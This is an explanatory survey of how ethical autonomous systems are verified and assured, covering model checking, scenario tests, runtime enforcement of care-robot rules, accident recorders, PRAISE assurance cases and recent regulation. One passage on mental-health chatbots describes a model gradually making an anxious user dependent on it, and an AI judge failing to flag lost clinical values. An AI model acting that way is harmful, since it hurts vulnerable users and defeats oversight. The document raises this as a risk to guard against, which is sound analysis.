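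Dennis and colleagues verified the agent by model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a system and looks for one that breaks a stated property. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that their model checker, AJPF, examines the code that the agent will run in service. The result therefore does not depend on a simplified copy of the program. AJPF covered every combination of the four landing places, fifteen in all if at least one is always available. It confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field.

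The general property is that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, no plan it believes to be available is less unethical. AJPF's property language includes the operator □, meaning "always", as *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) sets out, and it can refer to an agent's beliefs. One way to write the property in logic is therefore:

□ ( select(*p*) → ¬∃*q* ( B available(*q*) ∧ *q* ≺ *p* ) )

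Here B means "the agent believes" and *q* ≺ *p* means that *q* is less unethical than *p* under the policy. This formula is a reconstruction from the descriptions in words. For the road, it becomes □ ( select(road) → ¬B available(empty field) ).

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* states the property slightly more strongly: the agent selects a violating plan only if all the other options were worse. This cannot hold when there are ties. Choosing either the road or the field with power lines violates only the principle about property, so neither counts as worse. Dennis and Fisher mention that the objects at risk under the power lines could include other aircraft, so the two options may still differ morally.

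Other people still have to establish several things that the proof does not cover. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner's camera misses a family having a picnic, the planner could label the field as empty and the aircraft could land on the family, but the proof would still be correct. It would also be correct if the planner had overlooked a better landing place, or if the policy had ranked property above people. The proof covers only exceptional situations, since the design assumes that designers have already verified or tested the system's normal behaviour.

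Drechsler and Plump (2026) likewise say in *Formal Raising* that any guarantee about their reasoning program is relative to the chosen specification and model of the world. If the software that describes a situation fails to recognise that a message is manipulative, the program can reason correctly and still recommend sending it. The program compares actions by counting violations at each priority level, starting from the highest. When two actions tie at every level, it reports that the ethical model does not decide between them, and a person can then choose. The landing agent could usefully do the same for the road and the power lines, if there is time to ask anyone.

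Model checking gives stronger support than testing could for the claim that the agent follows its stated principles, because testing covers only a sample of situations. To conclude that the aircraft will follow them in flight, engineers also need to argue that its labels and beliefs will be accurate enough. The evidence for that has to come from testing the sensors and the planner.

It also matters that the agent reasons symbolically, using explicit statements and rules. Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify systems that learn their ethics entirely from data, leaving testing as the alternative. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, describes a trade-off in which symbolic designs are often easier to verify but machine learning usually handles large problems better.

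### Three layers to certify

Most of the time, an autonomous aircraft can choose what to do without ethical reasoning. *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) divides an autonomous system into three layers so that certifiers can look for different evidence about each. The last column below is an invented example.

| Layer | What it handles | In an uncrewed aircraft | In a care robot |
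|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control in the expected environment | Keeping stable and on course | Stopping before it bumps into a chair |
| Rules | Decisions in situations the designers anticipated | The rules of the air | Reminding a patient when medication is due |
| Principles | Decisions in unexpected or critical situations, including whether to break a rule | Choosing where to crash-land | Deciding whether to leave a sleeping patient to fetch help for another |

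For the middle layer, designers can often start from written rules. Certifiers could ask for evidence that the aircraft follows the air rules that a human pilot should follow. Fisher and colleagues suggest finding further requirements by asking what a human must do to be licensed for the same job. They distinguish the abilities that licensing bodies test from those they assume. The assumed abilities could be a problem for the top layer in particular, because examiners presumably don't test whether a pilot would rather hit a shed than a child. Where a licensing body has relied on ordinary human decency, somebody will have to write the requirement from scratch.

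The landing agent belongs to the top layer, and the proof about it does not cover whether the aircraft can hold a steady course to the field. The Value Driven Agent fits this division less neatly because it applies its learned principle in every cycle, even when it is only deciding whether to charge its battery. A fault in the principle could therefore affect routine behaviour as well as emergencies.

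### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher reject the argument, sometimes made by designers, that a system is correct by construction once stakeholders have approved an explicit list of values and priorities. Their reason is a mistake in one of their own systems, a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night.

The home applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. It requires, among other conditions, that the good outweigh the bad and that the bad not be a means to the good. The designers assigned a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because the lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and starting an evacuation would therefore have a total value of 9.

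But people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was both a bad consequence and a means of getting everyone out, so the principle forbade the plan. Starting an evacuation in the dark would have achieved nothing, so the house did not start one. The modellers had missed this, and residents asked to approve the same list of values would probably have missed it too.

Dennis and Fisher say that the developers could not agree on a satisfactory solution. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself. By the paper's definitions, this change alone would not fix its simplified model, because another condition requires at least one intended consequence to have a positive value. The model lists only two intended consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave, but it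 assigns the value of 10 to people being safe. If consequences without a stated value count as zero, the house would not evacuate people even in daylight. The full system may not have this fault, but the fault is another example of how hard such mistakes are to see.

From such experiences, Dennis and Fisher distinguish two types of property to check. One type concerns the implementation, such as whether the system always chooses the least unethical option according to its ethical theory. In one of their examples, a robot used Asimov's laws of robotics to decide whether to step in when a person walked towards danger. The model checker examined every way two or three possible interventions could compare under the laws. It found that the robot violated the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every alternative violated the first or second. This confirmed the implementation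 but did not establish whether a robot should follow Asimov's laws.

The other type of check concerns particular scenarios. For the smart home, the property checked was that the house always evacuates when there is a fire, by day or night. This states the right outcome without mentioning double effect, so a model checker can use it to expose a bad theory or a badly written model. Dennis and Fisher also count the emergency landings as checks of this type, and regard them as closer to validation than to verification.

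Scenario properties provide some evidence that the principles suit their use. They work best when the right answer is obvious, as it is in a burning house. For a dilemma like that of the ant and the grasshopper, people would first have to agree on which outcome to require. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formal properties into ordinary language so that stakeholders can compare them with what they wanted. A certifier would also need an argument that the scenarios include the situations most likely to go wrong, because people don't write properties for problems they haven't foreseen.

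### Asking ethicists

Comparing the system's answers with those of experts is another way to check whether its principles are suitable. Anderson and Anderson call this an ethical Turing test. Ethicists respond to the same dilemmas as the machine, which passes if enough of its answers match theirs.

Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions to test principles that GenEth had learned from example cases. They agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. The ethicist who disagreed most often agreed on 21 questions, or 75%. The project's own ethicist agreed every time, and without those answers the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The test did not cover the care robot's ten clauses, which came later.

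This is limited evidence, even leaving aside philosophers' general doubts about moral Turing tests. Some of the questions repeated cases that GenEth had learned from, so agreement on those mainly shows that the learning worked. The written questions also state the morally relevant facts, which a robot would have to detect. Finally, an agreement rate counts every mismatch equally. If 12% of a care robot's choices differed from an ethicist's, the result might be a few unnecessary reminders, or a patient's death because the robot didn't alert anyone.

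The ethicists could also all be wrong. They may have similar training, and none of them has to live with the robot. Their agreement gives some reason to think that the program's answers were morally right, but how strong a reason depends on how good their judgment is. Anyone who cites their agreement in an assurance argument as evidence that the principles suit a care home must show that the questions resemble what happens there and that these ethicists are good judges of it.

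### When the experts' model fails its own test

A test of this kind compares only final answers, whereas Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, also compare the rules. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and apply it to the familiar case of a patient who refuses medication from a care robot.

The rules use the severity of the patient's illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Each rule has a certainty between 0 and 1.

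Dyoub and Lisi first convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows how one statement leads to another through the rules. They trace the possible paths to look for structural errors (missing connections, contradictions, circular rules and redundant rules) and find none.

They then compare the model with a reference model, which domain experts should supply, and find two gaps. The original rules do not consider the long-term consequences of missing the medication, and none of them makes the robot try again later if the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high. If a moderately ill patient in good mental condition refused the medication, the original robot would simply have accepted the refusal. The structural check could not have revealed these gaps, because rules can fit together and still omit something important.

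Dyoub and Lisi add the missing parts and then run two tests. They calculate the truth value of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the lowest truth value among the rule's conditions by the rule's certainty.

In the first test, severe illness has a truth value of 0.9, poor mental condition has a truth value of 0.8, and the rule has a certainty of 0.9. High risk therefore has a truth value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The experts required a value above 0.7, so the model passes.

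In the second test, the patient is moderately ill and in good mental condition, and the long-term consequences are medium. The experts required "try again later" to be true to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate a degree of 0.64 and conclude that the model still contains an error.

The error may lie in the reference model instead. By the paper's formula, the result should be even lower than 0.64. Low risk is true to degree 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rule that leads from low risk to trying again has a certainty of 0.8, so the result is 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512. The corrected model has the same rules and certainties as the reference model, so the reference model fails the test too. To pass, the certainties of the two rules would have to multiply to more than 0.875, for example 0.94 each.

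People who write a reference model therefore need to check that its rules and its tests are compatible. Otherwise engineers could spend a long time correcting a model that already matches what the experts wrote. If the reference is consistent and there is a separate argument for trusting the experts, a match with the reference supports the claim that the principles suit their use. This example is also small, because Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that estimates risk and were still working on the rest.

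### Enforcing rules while the robot works

Checks made before a robot is used depend on predictions about what it will encounter. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, add a program that monitors the robot while it operates and directs its actions when an ethical rule applies. They call the method SLEEC@run.time, after rules that are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

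A SLEEC rule has a default and a series of exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. One applies at mealtimes:

- If the patient is not ready to eat, remind them.
- Unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently within five minutes, or else alert a nurse.
- Unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse.
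- Unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

The enforcement program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep", runs a formal model of the rules, and sends any resulting obligation to the robot. The robot's own software carries out the obligation, which takes precedence over whatever the robot had planned. Before use, designers can check the formal model for contradictions, such as orders to open and close a door at the same time, and for rules that can never apply.

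To validate the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and suggested changes. One proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted that view.

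All four experts work in fields related to computer science and have published on SLEEC methods, so they were qualified to judge whether the rules were well formed. Patients and nurses might have raised different objections, so the interviews give only modest support to the claim that the rules suit a rehabilitation centre.

De Sanctis and colleagues then tested the enforcement program with 750 random combinations of conditions, and it produced the expected obligation every time. It added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average, and 104 at most, between a change in conditions and the arrival of the order. In further tests with artificial sets of rules, the formal model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This would matter for sets with hundreds of clauses, but the nine rules have only about two dozen.

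The perfect score shows that the program applies the rules as written. De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected obligations from those same rules, so a bad rule would pass all 750 tests. The mealtime rule may be one. In the formal version, an exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions hold as well. For a patient who is not ready to eat and is at risk of hypoglycaemia, the published definitions give these results:

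| The patient is | The rule requires the robot to |
|---|---|
| Awake | Remind the patient to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wake the patient gently within five minutes, or else alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep | Alert a nurse |

Only the patient in REM sleep gets a nurse straight away. The smartwatch that tracks glucose sends its data only to the robot, so the staff may have no other warning. Similarly, under the exercise rule, a patient who completes every repetition but is in pain will see the next exercise a minute later, because the exception for physical problems applies only to patients who did too few repetitions and have already been encouraged.

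De Sanctis and colleagues did this deliberately in the exercise rule, to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They say that the robot's main program should deal with severe physical problems. That division is reasonable, but enforced orders override earlier plans, so someone would have to check that an order to show the next exercise cannot override an emergency response.

Another rule seems to contain a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it should do nothing. Nobody has asked at first, so the robot would never ask if it followed the rule as printed. The intended wording is probably "unless permission was already asked".

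The enforcement program also cannot detect a missing rule. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they call a state "ethics-respectful" when it triggers no rule. If the rules are incomplete, the robot may be in a state they call "ethics-disregarding" that also triggers no rule, and the program does nothing in either case.

There is also less evidence about real robots than about the software. The 750 tests used simulated conditions. De Sanctis and colleagues tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the correct obligations, but that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the five minutes for waking a patient. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that in another project, on catching debris in space, some requirements seemed satisfied in simulation until researchers tried them on physical hardware.

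Runtime enforcement thus supports the claim that the robot follows its stated principles, even in situations that nobody tested beforehand. An assurance argument still has to show that the sensors report conditions correctly and that the robot carries out its orders.

Operators can replace the rules while the robot is running. This makes it easy to repair a rule like the one about the door, but the new rules may differ from those the certifier approved. For systems that adapt to their users, Dennis and Fisher suggest repeating the checks against standard scenarios and raising an alarm if the new preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

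Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a robot should monitor whether it is still operating within the limits its certificate assumed. For example, it might detect that a sensor meant to report twenty times a second now reports only ten times. The robot would not renew its own certificate, but it could take precautions or notify an operator. They also point out that a certificate means that, legally, people can consider the system safe enough, not that its safety is guaranteed.

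### After an accident

When a robot hurts someone, investigators need to know what it detected and did. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record data from the robot's sensors and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. Winfield, Jirotka and others later planned mock accidents, with volunteers playing the people involved, to try out such investigations.

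IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out how much information users, certifiers, accident investigators and other groups should be able to obtain. For each group it defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check, so a buyer can require one level for investigators and another for patients.

Suppose the robot only reminded the patient with diabetes to eat, and a nurse found her unconscious at lunchtime. The table gives three possible explanations and the data a recorder would need to store to distinguish them.

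| Possible explanation | What the recorder needs to hold | What the finding would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The watch reported normal glucose when it was low | The raw readings, to compare with a blood test | The assumption that the sensors are accurate |
| The robot detected the risk, but the rule required only a reminder | The conditions, the obligation and the version of the rules | The claim that the rules suit these patients |
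| The rule required an alert, but the robot did not send it | The order from the enforcement program and the robot's response | The claim that the robot follows its rules |

Sensor data alone would not distinguish the second explanation from the third. Investigators also need the rules that were in force at the time, because an operator may have changed them since. A complete record could show that the robot followed its rule and that the rule failed this patient. To judge whether the designers should have known better, investigators would have to ask the people who wrote and approved the rule what they had considered.

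## Assurance cases for ethical acceptability

The people responsible for a robot will give more reliable answers about its behaviour if they wrote down their reasons for judging it ethically acceptable before it entered service, when nobody had yet been hurt. An assurance case sets out these reasons so that a reviewer can dispute one step without rejecting the whole argument.

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount that the UK offshore industry formally adopted them after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Porter and colleagues propose using the same method to support the broader claim that using a particular system in a particular place is ethically acceptable.

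### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw assurance arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of diagram symbols from the University of York. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples below are invented.

| Element | Role | Example for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot responds acceptably when a patient refuses medication |
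| Strategy | Describes how smaller goals support a larger one | Consider each way in which a response could wrong the patient |
| Solution | Refers to an item of evidence | Report on 200 supervised refusals |
| Context | Fixes what the claim covers | Care homes with a nurse on duty at night |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The list of possible wrongs is complete |
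| Justification | A reason for including or wording an element | Nurses proposed dividing the problem this way |

Two smaller goals might support the goal in the table: that the robot does not press patients who have a good reason to refuse, and that it alerts a nurse whenever a missed dose would be dangerous. The author draws arrows from the main goal to these two to assert that, if both are true, the main goal is true. The strategy explains this step to the reader but does not change the claims. The arrows may not form loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

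An author can also leave a goal undeveloped and mark it with a hollow diamond. An accurate diagram for the Value Driven Agent would have a diamond under the goal about good reasons to refuse, because the robot has no input for a patient's reasons.

An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to. If the list of possible wrongs left out humiliating a patient in front of visitors, the main goal could be false even if all the evidence below were sound.

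GSN's core notation has arrows for support but none for attack, which is the only relation in Dung's frameworks. A core GSN diagram therefore has no symbol for the objections its developers considered. The 2021 version of the standard adds symbols for challenges and recommends critical debate as a way to evaluate an argument. It also warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

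### Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy

Porter and colleagues call their template PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance". Its top goal is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in the intended context. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

Their example is an imagined robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. Three modules of the argument cover the service's benefits, its risks and the limits it places on people's autonomy. A fourth module, on justice, uses their results and directly supports the top goal. The four modules correspond to four principles from medical ethics. A fifth module, on transparency, supplies the information the others need.

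The benefits module identifies who gains from the service and how. Passengers may travel more easily and cheaply, and residents may breathe cleaner air. The manufacturer, the operator and their workers may earn money, and the city council may save some. For each benefit, the case must establish what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the people who receive it. Tests can help estimate likelihood, and Porter and colleagues suggest asking the people concerned how much each benefit matters to them. The results go into a table, which the paper calls a benefits matrix.

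The module also needs to show that the benefits will last, but the only support the paper describes is that someone will monitor them. Monitoring could detect a decline in air quality but wouldn't correct it, so the case also needs a commitment to act on bad results. The robo-taxi example includes one later, when the council agrees to reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold.

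The module on risks has a similar structure and ends in a matrix of residual risks, those that remain after precautions. Besides collisions, it covers the risks that the taxi's cameras might invade pedestrians' privacy, that its software might work less well for groups missing from its training data, and that its manufacture might exploit workers. It also counts human taxi drivers among the people at risk. Porter and colleagues accept that some risks are justifiable, for instance because they are small or because the people who bear them also benefit. They leave open how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy, and how much of either is tolerable.

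The autonomy module separates rational control from physical control. Physical control requires that people can stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi, or that it can stop safely by itself. For rational control, the case must support four claims about the people affected:

- The service does not unduly nudge or coerce them.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to features of the world that they would want it to respond to. A passenger travelling alone at night, for example, might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
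- They can give informed consent or opt out.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so Porter and colleagues suggest that trusted regulators could consent on their behalf. But if the same regulator were deciding whether to approve the service, its consent would be evidence in the case it had to assess before consenting, and GSN forbids this kind of loop. A different body would have to speak for the pedestrians, or the regulator would have to consult them first.

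### The justice argument

The justice module takes the three matrices and asks whether the distribution of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy is equitable. There are three steps:

| Step | What might go wrong with the robo-taxis | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unacceptable combinations of roles | Pedestrians bear risks and gain nothing, or drivers lose their work without compensation | Make the streets safer for pedestrians, retrain the drivers |
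| Avoid entrenching existing inequalities | Disabled passengers cannot use the taxis, or poorer residents have to go further to find affordable transport | Change the vehicles or the service |
| Agree on what remains | Residents doubt the promised environmental benefits | Publish the air-quality data |

If the unacceptable combinations cannot be removed, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would be unethical.

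This makes PRAISE stricter than a method that adds up benefits and harms. Suppose the taxis saved passengers a million hours a year but exposed cyclists to a slightly higher risk, with no benefit to the cyclists. If benefits and harms were added up, the saved hours could outweigh the risk. Under PRAISE, the operator would first have to offer the cyclists some benefit, however many hours the passengers saved.

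In the last step, specialists from several disciplines meet the affected groups or their representatives and follow a procedure adapted from the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They compare their intuitive judgments with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal considerations, propose changes to the service, and continue until everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise.

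Reaching agreement in this way does not guarantee that the service meets the standard of reasonable rejection. A residents' representative might accept a bad offer because the operator's lawyers were intimidating, although the residents had good grounds to reject it. Conversely, an operator might prevent agreement by unreasonably refusing to pay for the drivers' retraining. Porter and colleagues say that "reasonably reject" is a normative term, not a prediction about who will object. They base it partly on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which people look for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. They admit that real people do not always have this aim, so they recommend good representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused.

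These are sensible precautions, but the pattern provides no test for whether an objection is reasonable. The top goal therefore depends on the participants' moral judgment. Evidence can inform that judgment, for example by showing how many drivers would lose their jobs, but the participants still have to decide what the drivers are owed.

The result also depends on whom the case counts as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the people who mine minerals for the taxis, those who label training images, and future generations. They warn that a narrow scope could become "wilful myopia". An overlooked group has no entry in any matrix, so its interests will not come up in the justice argument unless a participant notices the omission. The pattern also leaves out responsibility. Porter and colleagues expect a separate argument to cover who is responsible for an accident.

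### Where the audit trail fits

An agent's audit trail would belong in the part of the transparency module that covers what happens inside the system. The module also covers the developers' decisions, such as why they chose one set of training data over another, and the agent's trail cannot provide that information.

The table below assumes that the paper's robo-taxi is a value-driven system and keeps an audit trail, although the paper does not present it as value-driven.

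| Claim in the case | What the trail could contribute | What else the case would need |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi responds to what passengers care about | A record that it accepted a second booking without considering that its passenger was alone at night | Interviews with passengers |
| The taxi does not deceive passengers | A comparison between the reason it gave a passenger and the argument it recorded | Evidence that the recorded argument produced the action |
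| People continue to monitor hazards | The number of near misses, and the priorities that applied in each | Reports from people whom the sensors did not detect |
| The service does not entrench inequality | Which bookings it refused, and why | A survey of people who never book |
| The benefits matter to those who receive them | Very little | Consultation |
| People have consented | At most, a record that they pressed a button | Evidence that they understood and could have refused |
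| Nobody could reasonably reject the service | The priorities that people need to discuss | A moral judgment about those priorities |

A single record provides little evidence about the claims in the left-hand column, which concern the service as a whole. A year of records is more useful because it can reveal patterns that nobody could see in one decision. For example, it could show that the taxis refuse wheelchair users twice as often as other passengers, even though each refusal had an acceptable reason such as a lack of space. The justice argument would have to include an explanation of this pattern.

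The trail is weakest for people who are absent from the inputs. For example, if the taxis drive a cheap minibus service out of business, a resident who now walks further to a bus stop never appears in the taxis' records.

Porter and colleagues insist that PRAISE is a tool to support human deliberation. They do not want it turned into an algorithm or followed mechanically as a checklist. A value-driven taxi that filled in the template from its own records would therefore not produce the kind of case they intend.

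They also say that the robo-taxi is hypothetical, and they leave real cases to future work. They suggest judging the pattern by whether people can apply it in practice, whether it uncovers issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make a system fairer. In the longer term, they propose testing whether the public welcomes and adopts approved systems more than others. This test seems less convincing, because people may welcome a harmful system that is cheap and well advertised.

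### Other ways to build an ethical case

PRAISE fixes its principles in advance, and stakeholders then help apply them and check the result, which may lead to changes in the pattern. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, put more emphasis on how a project team works from the start. They argue that audits and documentation tools often come too late to influence how a team thinks. They propose that teams build the case throughout design, development and deployment, with affected people taking part in the deliberation. The steps are the usual ones in safety engineering, though the goal might be fairness or sustainability instead of safety. The team states the goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy and finds the evidence.

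Burr and Leslie consider participation necessary for moral legitimacy and think it also helps prevent "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical language as publicity. Early participation also has a practical advantage, because residents can object to a robo-taxi project's choice of streets at the start but may only be able to ask for compensation once the case is finished. Early participation does not settle who represents the residents, and a company could still invite those most likely to agree.

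*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from users' requirements. It adapts a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, in which analysts identify a loss stakeholders would find unacceptable, work out which actions could lead to it, and derive requirements to prevent those actions. Suppliers answer a checklist and provide evidence, which ethics experts or regulators validate.

Their worked example is about transparency. One possible loss is that an AI system can no longer explain its choices in a way that users understand, and one action that could cause this is giving a wrong explanation. The analysis leads to four requirements. The system should:

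- display explanations beside its decisions;
- display how faithful the explanations are;
- confirm that the data used to measure faithfulness resemble the real inputs;
- document its methods.

A system could meet all four requirements while giving wrong explanations. It would only have to display a low faithfulness score next to each one and document how it calculated the score. Zhou and Chen derive the requirements from a constraint that forbids wrong explanations, but none of the requirements sets a minimum score. A reviewer who checked the requirements one by one could miss this, so someone should also check that together they are enough to satisfy the constraint.

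The focus on users may also exclude the people with the most at stake. Zhou and Chen apply their platform to software that shortlists job applicants. They define users as people who rely on an AI system to inform their decisions, which here would mean recruiters. Applicants fit only the category "visitors/general public", which is missing from the model of how stakeholders depend on one another. Under PRAISE, applicants would be affected stakeholders, and the justice argument would have to cover them.

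When a language model drafts the case, as in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, a conventional program decides whether to admit the draft to the official record. The program makes five checks:

- Every claim has a link to evidence, or carries a label saying that it is an assumption for a person to approve.
- The evidence comes from an authorised type of source.
- The argument includes all the steps that the rules require.
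- No claims directly contradict each other, unless the argument presents the conflict openly as an objection.
- The stored history of each generated passage is complete.

The paper describes this as preventing unsupported claims from entering the record. More accurately, it prevents claims without links. Suppose the language model drafted the claim that patients do not feel pressured by the care robot, and linked it to an approved report on battery tests. The claim would pass the first two checks because the link exists and the source is authorised. Someone who understands the claim still has to read the report. The paper acknowledges that links to sources do not guarantee correctness, and that the rules behind the checks may be biased or morally wrong. Its evaluation consists of a design analysis and some examples, with no trial on real cases.

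In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose a way to assure language models that give mental health support, modelled on how society assures the work of human therapists. Developers would have to show that three things fit together: a statement of values grounded in clinical practice, training that instils those values, and supervision that detects gradual harm. The values must be explicit, they argue, because clinicians, regulators and users cannot challenge values that nobody has stated. They also warn that when training uses one language model to judge another, the judge may fail to detect the loss of clinical values if commercial incentives shaped it.

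Supervision matters because some harms appear only over months. A model might reassure an anxious user every evening and gradually make that user dependent on it. Each reply could pass review and have a reasonable justification in the audit trail. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate whole series of conversations. The same concern applies to a care robot that persuades a patient to take her tablets by warning her every night.

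### Do assurance cases work?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in midair over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many who helped prepare it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for thirty years.

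Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and that the accident could have been avoided. The review is therefore evidence that an organisation can be reassured by a worthless safety case it produced, but not that the method is useless. He recommended shorter, clearer cases, written by people who know the aircraft.

The assumption that a system is "safe anyway" has an ethical counterpart. A care home may assume that its robot treats patients acceptably because it has used the robot for three years without complaints, but some patients may not know how to complain or may be afraid to.

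Researchers have also looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease based *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) on a survey of real safety arguments. Zhou and Chen cite a later systematic review by Shahandashti and colleagues of "assurance weakeners", which include logical fallacies and gaps in the evidence.

Such research shows that fallacies occur in real arguments, which is a good reason to train reviewers to find them. It is less informative about whether assurance cases prevent harm, because a system may be safe even if its case is badly argued, and removing every fallacy from a case may still leave a false assumption in it. To find out whether the cases help, researchers would need to compare similar systems approved with and without them. That would be hard to arrange, because industries that require safety cases usually have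 other strict rules.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Leveson recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

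The objection seems at least as strong for ethical acceptability. A crash is hard to overlook, but a developer who wants to believe that patients don't mind the robot's warnings can interpret their silence as contentment. The developer also has a financial interest in the conclusion and may choose which patients to interview.

One reply is to include the opposing arguments in the case. A reviewer of the care robot could add the claim that patients stay silent because they fear losing their place in the home. This undercuts the inference from silence to contentment, and whoever wrote the case must then answer it or weaken the original claim. The extension to GSN allows the challenge to stay visible in the diagram. Reviewers could then use Dung's theory to determine which claims survive, but only among the arguments that somebody entered. The standard recommends evaluating the case critically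 during writing, at approval and during maintenance.

Independent review is another safeguard, since outsiders have less reason to want approval. But appointing an outsider is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave criticised as lax. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse approval, and should not depend on the developer for future contracts. For an ethical case, some reviewers should also come from the groups that bear the risks, because an independent engineer may miss a humiliation that any patient would recognise.

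Engineers can also separate the main argument from a confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting a particular step or item of evidence. This makes it harder to hide a weak step among strong ones. In the care robot's case, the main argument might cite the 200 supervised refusals, and the confidence argument would explain why those refusals resemble ordinary ones and what doubts remain.

PRAISE includes a confidence argument for its choice of principles, which summarises reasons that Porter and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, such as the principles' overlap with the values in many published AI guidelines. Widespread agreement is some reason to accept the principles. However, the people who chose them also wrote the argument for trusting them, and a confidence argument can be as biased as the main one unless somebody else challenges it.

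### What laws and companies require

European law requires some of the records that an assurance case could use. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* notes that the EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential benefits. These systems must log events automatically, but they could comply without recording any moral argument, and the Act does not require an ethical assurance case.

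The EU has also delayed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including the assessment of benefits. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, so it might cover a care robot.

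Requirements in the United States vary by state and city. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, another safety law for developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026). New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools for differences in results by applicants' sex, race and ethnicity. An employer can satisfy that rule without showing that the differences are small or that the tool is ethically acceptable in any broader sense.

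In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would continue to support state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026).

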